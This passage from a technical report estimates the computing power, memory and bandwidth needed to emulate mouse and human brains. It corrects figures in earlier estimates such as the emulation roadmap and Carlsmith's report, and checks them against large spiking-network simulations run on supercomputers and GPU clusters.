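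*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* gives no computing figures for levels 1 and 2, which describe the brain as a set of functional modules or connected regions, or for level 11, which covers quantum effects. The range usually quoted from the roadmap, 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, covers levels 3 to 9.

The number of neurons has little effect on these results. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons, and using 86 billion instead would lower the figures by 14 per cent. The large increases come from splitting each neuron into thousands of compartments, tracking hundreds or thousands of substances in each compartment, and shortening the time step.

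Some of the printed figures contain mistakes. Carlsmith (2020) noticed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the values for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not 10¹⁸. At level 5, the roadmap lists 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment but then multiplies this count by 10,000 steps per second. If the count really is per millisecond, the total should be 10²¹.

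An appendix to the roadmap has a larger error. It describes 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 one-byte numbers per compartment. That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes, but the printed total is 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the printed total as the upper end of the roadmap's storage range. The same row of the appendix gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on 1,200 operations per compartment. Simulating a compartment for one millisecond normally takes 1,200 operations, which would make the total 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

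In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. With the correction to level 4, levels 4 to 6 require 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The poll is weak evidence about biology, since the organisers invited people interested in emulation.

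### Point neurons and five-compartment neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues work out two cases near the simpler end of the roadmap. In the first, every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and each synapse produces a current that rises and fades after a spike.

In the second, each neuron has five compartments, enough to represent some of the processing in its branches. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes. A compartment has at least four variables and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond to simulate. The synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with use, because each has a supply of transmitter that runs down and recovers.

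Neither case includes long-term changes in synaptic strength, so these emulations could not form new memories. They also leave out glia and neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate how much computation is needed to fit a model to data before it runs, which could be large.

For a mouse, their overview gives 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. Multiplying by 70 million neurons gives

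0.02 to 0.28 petaFLOP/s and 1.05 to 2.1 terabytes,

where a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They summarise this as about 0.1 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes.

The computing figure is too low for a time-based simulation with 0.1 ms steps. A mouse neuron has about 4,400 synapses, judging by the MICrONS sample of visual cortex. Updating them 10,000 times a second would take 44 million FLOP/s even at one operation per update, 11 times the top of the range. The per-neuron values therefore seem to be based on either event-driven synapses or much longer time steps. At 10 operations per update, a time-based model of the whole mouse brain would need about 31 petaFLOP/s. That agrees better with the same report's statement elsewhere that a time-based mouse emulation would need a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs).

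### From the mouse to the human brain

The simplest way to scale these values up is to multiply them by 86 billion neurons. This gives 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory.

Starting from synapses gives a much wider range. The table assumes 300 trillion synapses in the human brain, in line with the rough total of a few hundred trillion, and 10 operations each time the program updates a synapse or processes a spike. It uses time steps of 0.1 ms and an average of one spike per second. A point neuron needs 40,000 FLOP/s and a five-compartment neuron needs 4 million, the top of the range for the mouse.

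| | Neurons, FLOP/s | Synapses, FLOP/s | Total, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, time-based | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Five compartments, time-based | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Point neurons, event-driven synapses | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Five compartments, event-driven synapses | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |

If the program updates every synapse at every step, the choice of neuron model hardly affects the total computation. With event-driven synapses, a five-compartment model requires more than 50 times as much computation as a point-neuron model, because the neurons' own equations then make up most of the computation. Switching to event-driven synapses reduces the total by a factor of about 90 for the five-compartment model and almost 5,000 for the point-neuron model.

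The scaled-up mouse values are closest to the event-driven rows. The highest value equals the last row because both use 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. The lowest is about four times the point-neuron total, and the two would be equal if the average firing rate were 7.5 spikes per second instead of one.

The two ways of estimating memory, from neuron counts and from synapse counts, agree much better. For a mouse neuron with 4,400 synapses, 15 to 30 kilobytes is about 3.4 to 6.8 bytes per synapse, or roughly one or two of the 4-byte numbers that Zanichelli and colleagues assume. At 4 to 8 bytes each, 300 trillion human synapses need 1.2 to 2.4 petabytes, close to the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes from the neuron count. The neuron's own state adds very little memory, since even five compartments have only a few dozen changing quantities in total.

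These figures cover the model's changing state but not its wiring. A program also has to store which neuron each synapse connects to, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or almost 5 bytes. The roadmap allows 4 bytes per connection, which is enough to distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, so it is too little unless the program uses shorter local addresses for nearby cells. Full addresses for 300 trillion synapses would add about 1.4 petabytes.

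Synaptic strengths may need less space than this. Bartol and colleagues (2015), whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. Storing an 8-bit strength and a 37-bit address for every synapse would take 1.7 petabytes, most of it for addresses.

Some modellers have avoided storing the wiring. Storing the synaptic strengths in Eugene Izhikevich's brain-sized simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step. This works when the connections follow a rule that the computer can repeat, but an emulation has to reproduce the connections of one particular brain, which no short rule can generate.

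### The largest computers

Two machines from 2024 are useful for comparison, although AI companies have since built larger clusters. El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, then had 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Those GPUs had about 8 petabytes of memory in total and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the lower precision that AI programs use.

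By the values scaled up from the mouse, El Capitan has 5 to 67 times the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, but only 2 to 4 times the memory. For the time-based versions, El Capitan would be about 17 times too slow, while Colossus would have more than three times the computing power needed. The largest machines of 2026 therefore have enough computing power for either of Zanichelli and colleagues' cases.

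Moving the data is harder. A time-based program has to read the state of every synapse 10,000 times a second. That state takes up 1.2 to 2.4 petabytes, so the program has to read 12 to 24 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so the 100,000 in Colossus can read about a third of an exabyte a second. Colossus would run the emulation at least 36 times slower than real time, even if its processors never had to wait for data from one another.

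Zanichelli and colleagues explain that this gap has been widening for decades. Peak computing speed has improved about threefold every two years, while memory speed has improved 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times as much memory.

Memory is also a tighter constraint than computing speed for a mouse emulation, though on a smaller scale. One recent GPU, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, is fast enough for 0.1 petaFLOP/s but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing 1.05 to 2.1 terabytes would require four to eight of them. Storing the scaled-up human model would require about 4,500 to 9,000.

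Event-driven programs need to move far less data, but the computer has to keep track of every spike in transit, which can offset much of the saving in a large, active network. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously, so only the synapses are event-driven in the table.

Some companies build chips for event-driven models. Intel's Hala Point system can hold 1.15 billion neurons, 16 times as many as a mouse has, but it can store only 128 billion synapses, about 111 per neuron. A mouse brain probably has 220 to 310 billion synapses, so the system could not hold a complete mouse brain if each real synapse needed its own stored synapse.

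An emulation also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 100 trillion FLOP/s for a detailed human body and several hundred trillion for an environment that could fool all the senses. Together, these would add only a few per cent to the lowest of the scaled-up human figures. For a mouse, an environment of that quality would take several times as much computing power as the brain, though a mouse may not need one.

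Computing may be one of the cheaper parts of emulating a human brain. A leading supercomputer costs about $600 million, while the electron microscopes needed to image the brain would cost at least $15 billion. This comparison holds only if something like the two simpler cases is enough for an emulation. An emulation at the roadmap's level 6 would need about 100,000 times the theoretical computing power of Colossus at its 2024 size.

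### Estimating from spikes through synapses

Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. The question was how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. The answer therefore applies more directly to a simulation than to an emulation. But Carlsmith's main method does model the brain's mechanisms, and its central calculation has the same form as the synapse term in the event-driven formula:

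10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith chose much lower rates, mainly because spikes use energy. Lennie (2003) calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If this is right, the average cannot be 7.5, the rate needed to raise the point-neuron total to the scaled-up mouse values.

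Recordings usually give higher firing rates than Lennie's energy calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in human cortex and hippocampus. But electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, and by one estimate more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may rarely fire. Lennie's calculation includes silent neurons, so it probably gives a better estimate of the average.

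The simplest way to model a spike's effect is to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. More detailed models track the current as it rises and fades, and one that Carlsmith discusses uses 40 operations for this. Carlsmith allows up to about 100 operations per spike and estimates an overall range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is also meant to cover learning and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. The best guess for this type of model is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

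That is roughly a sixth of the event-driven total for point neurons above, and far below the time-based totals. The low figure depends on inactive synapses requiring no computation. Carlsmith notes that updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, before multiplying by the operations per update. Carlsmith regards the need to update inactive synapses as an engineering problem with current hardware, not a requirement of the brain's work. A machine built before the hardware improves would still have to perform these updates.

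Carlsmith also considers an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit at body temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. An emulation could require more, since a computer may need many operations to imitate a physical process that simply happens in the brain. The limit still suggests that the brain does not use much of the detail at the roadmap's lower levels, such as the positions of individual molecules, as information.

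### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec took an older approach that did not require counting spikes. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because programmers already knew how to do some of its work. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. Matching the retina would take about a million such detections ten times a second:

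100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec then multiplied by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. He based that factor on volume, taking a 1,500 cm³ brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Other ratios give very different answers. A human retina covers roughly 1,100 mm² and is about 0.25 mm thick, so its volume is about 0.28 cm³, and it has roughly 100 million neurons.

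| Quantity compared | Brain divided by retina | Instructions per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, Moravec's ratio | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Volume, from the retina's area and thickness | about 4,400 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass | about 5,000 | 5 × 10¹² |
| Number of neurons | about 860 | 9 × 10¹¹ |

Mass and volume give almost the same ratio because both tissues have nearly the density of water. The neuron ratio is about a fifth as large because neurons are packed about five times as tightly in the retina as in the average human brain. Moravec's ratio is more than 20 times the ratio calculated from the retina's dimensions, and it would require a retina of only 0.015 cm³. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989 and gave a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴, which covers nearly all of these results.

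There is no strong reason to prefer any of the ratios. Volume would be the right choice if each cubic millimetre of nervous tissue did the same amount of computing, and neuron number if each neuron did. The retina is unusual because its job is fairly well understood and it does much less learning than the cortex. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight than those based on synapses, and notes that some deep-learning models of retinal cells point to higher numbers than Moravec's. An edge detector reproduces only part of what the retina does, without copying how its cells do it, so this method is little help in estimating the computing power an emulation would need.

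### Why neurons are not equal units

Multiplying the computing power or memory needed per neuron by the number of neurons assumes that every neuron needs the same amount. This assumption is especially doubtful for the human brain, because most of its neurons are the cerebellum's tiny granule cells.

If each neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes, the cerebellum would take up 80 per cent of the memory for a human emulation. But it has a much smaller share of the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. The neocortex has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, so the cerebellum holds only about 3 per cent of the synapses in the two regions combined. The modellers chose the cerebellar number from limited anatomical data, but even ten times as many synapses would raise the cerebellum's share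 to only 25 per cent.

A similar problem arises with fly neurons, which have about 390 synapses each, compared with about 3,500 for human neurons (300 trillion synapses divided by 86 billion neurons). Scaling up a time-based fly emulation by neuron count would therefore underestimate the computing power needed for a human one by a factor of about nine.

As with synapse counts, calculating the requirements of each region and cell type separately and adding the results solves both problems. Each granule cell can then be given few computing resources and each large cortical cell many.

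A deeper objection is that a single large neuron may do far more computing than a simple model allows. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of one pyramidal cell from the rat cortex, given the same inputs millisecond by millisecond. A good match required a network with five to eight layers, which takes roughly ten million operations per millisecond, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every human neuron needed such a network, emulating the brain would require almost 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 2,500 times the highest of the scaled-up mouse values.

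That total is probably much too high, even if the finding is correct. Few neurons are as complex as the one in the study, and applying its computing requirement only to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would reduce the total to 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The networks were also trained to imitate a detailed computer model of the cell rather than recordings from a living one, and a network trained to imitate something does not necessarily calculate it with the least computation. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. A compartment model can include those receptors directly. Zanichelli and colleagues write that two to five compartments are probably enough in many situations, and their five-compartment neuron needs at most 4 million FLOP/s.

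Others have tried to allow for this complexity without modelling individual cells. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, assumed 1,000 calculations for each spike through a synapse to cover interactions between inputs on the same branch, and arrived at 10¹⁹ calculations per second. This is close to the time-based totals above, though for a different reason.

The experts Carlsmith interviewed disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can safely be left out. Existing experiments cannot settle this, because no one can record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once in a living brain. A model that matched a whole nervous system could serve as a test, but no one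 has built one. As of Carlsmith's 2020 report, no model of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, even though computing power was never the obstacle.

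## Checking the arithmetic against simulations that have been run

The estimates so far multiply the number of neurons or synapses by an assumed amount of computing power for each one. Researchers have also run very large brain models, and the results give a rough check on those assumptions.

The check needs the computer's peak speed, the size of the model and the slowdown, which is the number of seconds the computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) calls this the real-time factor. A computer that runs a model 100 times slower than real time would have to be 100 times as fast to keep up, so

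peak capacity per neuron = peak FLOP/s × slowdown / number of neurons

Dividing by the number of synapses instead gives the peak capacity per synapse. Either result shows roughly how much rated computing power the same program would need to run in real time. This is normally more than the number of operations in the model, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

### A human-sized cerebellum

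Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, simulated 68 billion point neurons with 5.4 trillion synapses. They used all 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer, each a small computer linked to the others by a network. The machine had a peak speed of 11.3 petaFLOP/s. One second of activity took 578 seconds, so a minute would take almost ten hours. The check gives

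11.3 × 10¹⁵ × 578 / 68 billion ≈ 96 million FLOP/s per neuron,

which is 24 to 320 times the 0.3 to 4 million assumed earlier.

The neurons' equations can't account for a gap this large. Calculating the neurons' voltages took only 150 of the 578 seconds. Even in that time, the computer running at peak speed could have done about 2,500 operations per neuron for each 0.1 ms step. A basic leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs about four operations per step. The neurons in this model were somewhat more complicated, but not hundreds of times more.

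Synapse calculations took another 225 seconds, and sending spikes between nodes took 202. When Yamaura and colleagues ran a smaller model on 40,000 nodes, with the same amount of work per node, sending spikes took only 48 seconds.

### Capacity per synapse

Yamaura and colleagues also describe two models of the cortex that ran on the K computer. One had 1.51 billion neurons and used the whole machine. The other, built with their own software, had 6.04 billion and used 63,504 nodes.

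More recent runs have used GPUs. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated patches of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex on 32 Nvidia V100s. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated a whole brain of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when the neurons averaged about 7 spikes a second, and 119 times slower when they averaged 30.

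The table uses the lower of these slowdowns. It assumes a peak of 14 teraFLOP/s for a V100 and, as a round guess, 10 teraFLOP/s for each of Lu and colleagues' GPUs.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown | Peak FLOP/s per neuron | Peak FLOP/s per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 | 96 million | 1.2 million |
| Cortex, K computer, whole machine | 1.51 billion | 16.8 trillion | about 800 | 6 billion | 540,000 |
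| Cortex, K computer, 63,504 nodes | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 | 460 million | 110,000 |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 GPUs | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 | 1.6 billion | 280,000 |
| Whole human brain, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 | 110 million | 190,000 |

Capacity per neuron varies by a factor of about 60, largely because the models have from 80 to 11,000 synapses per neuron. Capacity per synapse varies by a factor of only 11, so it is the better figure to scale up.

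The lowest value, 110,000, is close to the 100,000 FLOP/s per synapse assumed earlier for a time-based simulation. At these rates, simulating a human brain with 300 trillion synapses would need a computer with a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The event-driven estimates, 6 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, therefore understate how large a computer this kind of software would need.

One reason is that much of the work in these programs does not depend on spikes. In Lu and colleagues' model, raising the firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes a second increased the running time by only 83 per cent. Extending the trend from the two lowest rates suggests that the model would still run about 53 times slower than real time if no neuron fired. In Yamaura and colleagues' test on 1,024 nodes, much weaker input to the cerebellum reduced the time spent on synapses only from about 225 to 209 seconds.

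### The fruit fly and the mouse

In 2024, Shiu and colleagues published a point-neuron model of the whole fly brain, based on the FlyWire wiring. At the same 110,000 to 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse, simulating FlyWire's 54.5 million synapses in real time would take 6 to 65 teraFLOP/s, about what one recent GPU can supply. This fits the conclusion of Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, that a single GPU can simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system.

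The male fly map has 125 million synaptic connections, so a model of it would need 14 to 150 teraFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the video-game demos built on this map included *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. These demos are weak evidence of how much compute the model would need, since most of those Mineault examined did not run the full loop.

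The largest detailed mouse simulation is a 2025 model of the whole cortex, run on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, 2025). Its neurons are far more detailed than those in the table. The program calculates ion flows and voltages in many compartments along each neuron's branches (Allen Institute, *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*).

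Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, also report that the mouse run simulated 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes and performed an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s of arithmetic. Even if the model had run in real time, that would be 810 million FLOP/s per neuron, about 200 times the most that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for a neuron with five compartments. If it ran slower than real time, the arithmetic per neuron for each simulated second would be proportionally higher.

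Detailed models can be slow even when they cover only a small part of a brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cites a model of one region of rat cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, which is about 860 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues' simulation of 86 billion point neurons, by comparison, ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

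### Why so much capacity goes unused

Feng and colleagues' own simulation, CerebroSim, is the newest human-sized run. It simulated 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They do not say how many seconds of brain activity they simulated, so the slowdown is unknown. The nodes sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 1.1 per cent of their combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The mouse model on Fugaku reached about 2 per cent of peak.

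If the K computer also worked at 1 to 2 per cent of its peak, the cerebellum model performed about 1 to 2 million operations per neuron per simulated second, which is within the assumed range of 0.3 to 4 million. The agreement is partly luck, because the assumed range is for mouse neurons with thousands of synapses, and the model's neurons had about 80. The same assumption gives 60 to 120 million for the smaller cortex model, whose neurons had 11,000 synapses each. Low use of the hardware could still account for most of the gap for the cerebellum model.

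Much of the waste comes from reading memory. When a spike arrives, the program fetches the data for each synapse but does little arithmetic with it. Suppose it reads 8 bytes and performs two operations per synapse. A LineShine node can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from its fastest memory, enough for 2 trillion operations. Its processors could perform 120.6 trillion, so they would run at 1.7 per cent of their peak.

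Communication between nodes adds to the delay. Golosio and colleagues call it the main bottleneck in large networks of point neurons. Each CerebroSim process sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of about 357 bytes. Network links usually need messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed, so Feng and colleagues calculate that messages this small would use about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity.

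The simulation program sent fewer messages by combining those that were going the same way. It also used the time a spike takes to travel along an axon to send the spike to another node before the receiving neuron needed it. These changes made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version that used standard communication methods.

Adding nodes helps only up to a point. When Feng and colleagues ran half the brain on all 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71 per cent because the computer could no longer finish communicating while it did other work. In Lu and colleagues' program, every GPU also has to wait for the slowest one at each step.

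Smaller networks avoid many of these delays. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* uses processors that keep their memory on the chip. It also cites neuroAIx, a system that ran a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time.

Yamaura and colleagues expected Fugaku to run their cerebellum model in real time because it would be 100 times as powerful as the K computer. Even with a hundredfold gain, the model would run almost six times slower than real time. The University of Electro-Communications puts Fugaku's speed at more than 400 petaFLOP/s, about 35 times the K computer's peak. At the same efficiency, the model would run about 16 times slower than real time.

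### Memory in practice

The simulations also suggest that a working program needs more than the 4 to 8 bytes per synapse assumed earlier for a model's changing state. In Golosio and colleagues' largest test, each GPU held 2.53 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes of memory, or up to 25 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 300 trillion synapses would take up to 7.5 petabytes, more than El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory.

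The cerebellum model used 0.80 petabytes, or about 148 bytes per synapse, but much of that memory probably held data about the neurons themselves because there were so few synapses per neuron.

Lu and colleagues' GPUs had only 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than 5 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses. Golosio and colleagues say that the model does not store information about individual synapses. CerebroSim can also save memory by regenerating synapses from random numbers as needed, but this method, like Izhikevich's, would not work for an emulation. In a test on part of the brain, regeneration and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original.

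Golosio and colleagues project that JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses while storing each synapse separately. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes the plan as a simulation on the scale of the entire human brain, but 20 billion neurons is closer to the number in the cortex alone. The largest network that Golosio and colleagues actually ran had 230 million neurons. For larger networks, they had a few processes build their share without simulating any activity, which tests whether a model would fit in memory but not how fast it would run.

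### Measured and statistical wiring

Among these simulations, only the fly models use wiring that researchers have traced from neuron to neuron. The others generate connections from rules. In the cerebellum model, the chance that two neurons connect depends on their types and positions, with values based on anatomical studies. The smaller cortex model on the K computer is a random network of 80 per cent excitatory and 20 per cent inhibitory neurons. The mouse cortex model uses atlases of cell types and of the pathways between regions, but these atlases do not specify individual synapses.

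Both whole-brain human models start from MRI scans. Lu and colleagues scanned a member of their own team and assigned neurons to each voxel according to its volume of grey matter. They then used diffusion MRI, which detects how water moves along nerve fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one voxel are to connect to those in another. An average voxel of cortex contains about 830,000 model neurons. The scan doesn't show which of them connect, or in which direction signals travel between voxels.

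Feng and colleagues used a similar method. They divided the cortex into 18,432 voxels, exactly the number of nodes in their largest run, which suggests they chose the divisions to suit the computer.

A human-sized neuron count therefore doesn't make either model a human emulation. By Zanichelli and colleagues' standard, an emulation also has to follow an accurate connectome. If Lu and colleagues generated their network again with different random numbers, they would get different connections with the same overall statistics. Neither version would contain the scanned person's memories, insofar as those memories depend on particular synapses.

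The models also have too few synapses. CerebroSim has about a third of the 300 trillion assumed for a human brain, and Lu and colleagues' model has less than a sixth. Lu and colleagues give an average of 1,000 inputs per neuron outside the cerebellum and 100 inside it, which comes to 23.9 trillion synapses, half of their published total. They may have counted each connection twice, once per receptor type, because the model has two types for excitatory signals and two for inhibitory ones. They estimate that ten times as many synapses would require about nine times as much hardware, or roughly 126,000 of their GPUs.

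The synapses in the two whole-brain models and the cerebellum model do not change strength with experience, so none of the three models can learn. Lu and colleagues also leave out the time spikes take to travel between neurons.

The researchers tested their model against functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. After they adjusted the model to fit the scans, its signals correlated with those from the resting person at 0.93 on average. But they made those adjustments using a version with only 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and they report that larger versions produced highly consistent signals. The match is therefore little evidence that the full model's 86 billion neurons behave like those in the person's brain.

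Lu and colleagues also used the model to predict how pleasant the person would find a series of pictures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the person's ratings over 30 trials. However, they estimated the input to the model's visual cortex from scans of the person looking at the pictures, rather than from the pictures themselves, so the person's own brain had already done part of the task.

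## Which uncertainties change the answer

An estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain is the product of several uncertain numbers. Most of them could be wrong by a factor between 1.4 and 20, but the level of detail required could change the result by a factor of up to 10¹⁵. More precise neuron counts would therefore barely narrow the estimate.

### How errors combine

Errors in a product are easiest to express as factors. Goriely's two confidence intervals for the average human brain together run from 61 to 99 billion neurons, a factor of 1.6. The memory per neuron, scaled up from the mouse, ranges from 15 to 30 kilobytes, a factor of 2. The highest estimate of total memory is therefore 3.2 times the lowest.

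That exaggerates the uncertainty, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the usual rule for adding errors then applies:

variance of log(X × Y) = variance of log X + variance of log Y + 2 × covariance

The variance measures how widely a value could spread, and the covariance measures how far the two errors tend to move together. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero. The combined factor f for the memory estimate then follows from

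log f = √((log 1.6)² + (log 2)²),

which gives 2.3 instead of 3.2, provided that the two ranges are equally cautious.

Because the rule squares each term, the largest error accounts for most of the total. Combining an error factor of 1.6 in the neuron count with a factor of 10 from another source gives a factor of 10.5, so a perfect neuron count would lower the combined factor by only 5 per cent.

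Errors are often correlated, especially in synapse estimates. Dividing Tang and colleagues' 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex by the lower count of 10.2 billion neurons gives about 16,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that ratio by the same neuron count gives 164 trillion again, even if the count is wrong, because its error cancels. But multiplying it by the higher count of 16.3 billion gives 262 trillion, 60 per cent too high.

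If a planner estimates the number of synapses by multiplying the neuron count by a separately measured number of synapses per neuron, any error in the neuron count shifts the estimated computing power for neurons and for synapses in the same direction. Treating the two estimates as independent would make their total look more certain than it is.

### Ranking the inputs

The table ranks the inputs for a human brain by how much they change each cost, where 1 is the largest effect. A dash means little or no direct effect. The table includes proofreading speed because it matters most for tracing.

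| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest | Computing | Image data | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 10¹⁵–10³⁰ FLOP/s | up to 10¹⁵ | 1 | indirect | indirect |
| Proofreading speed | 9–150 million person-years | 17 | – | – | 1 |
| Voxel width | 10 or 25 nm | about 16 | – | 1 | unclear |
| Synapses | 100–1,000 trillion | 10 | 2 | – | – |
| Neurons | 61–99 billion | 1.6 | 3 | – | 2 |
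| Volume | 1,000–1,400 cm³ | 1.4 | – | 2 | 3 |

The level of detail would still be the largest uncertainty in the computing estimates if the extreme levels were ruled out. Most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, and the computing requirements within that range differ by a factor of a million.

Whether the synapse count or the neuron count ranks second depends on the program. In a time-based simulation, ten times as many synapses need almost ten times the computing power. In the event-driven version with five-compartment neurons, most of the computation goes to the neurons' own equations. At one spike per second, going from 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses raises the total computing power needed by about 3 per cent if each spike takes 10 operations at a synapse, and by 25 to 30 per cent if it takes 100. With 300 trillion synapses, going from 61 to 99 billion neurons raises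 the total by more than half in either case.

Voxel width is mostly a choice, which researchers can make by testing how well software traces neurons at each width. An MRI scan can remove most of the uncertainty about one person's brain volume. Imaging 30 different molecules would increase the amount of data more than switching from 25 nm to 10 nm voxels.

Neuron count and brain volume affect the tracing estimate almost equally, because the work depends on the total length of the neurons' branches. The speed of proofreading matters far more than either. The low figure in the table is based on PATHFINDER's reported speed, and the high figure is based on manual proofreading.

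### Errors as delays

A computing estimate that is too low by a factor f delays an emulation until hardware catches up. If peak computing speed triples every two years, the delay is

2 × log f / log 3 years.

A factor of 1.6 would take about ten months to make up. The difference between 77 and 86 billion neurons would take two to three months, and the tenfold range for synapses about four years. A millionfold error in the level of detail would take 25 years, and the full factor of 10¹⁵ would take 63.

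These delays are longer if memory speed is the limit, because memory speed has improved only 1.6-fold every two years. At that rate, going from the lowest to the highest neuron count adds two years, and going from the lowest to the highest synapse count adds almost ten. A well-funded project could avoid the shorter delays by buying more processors.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

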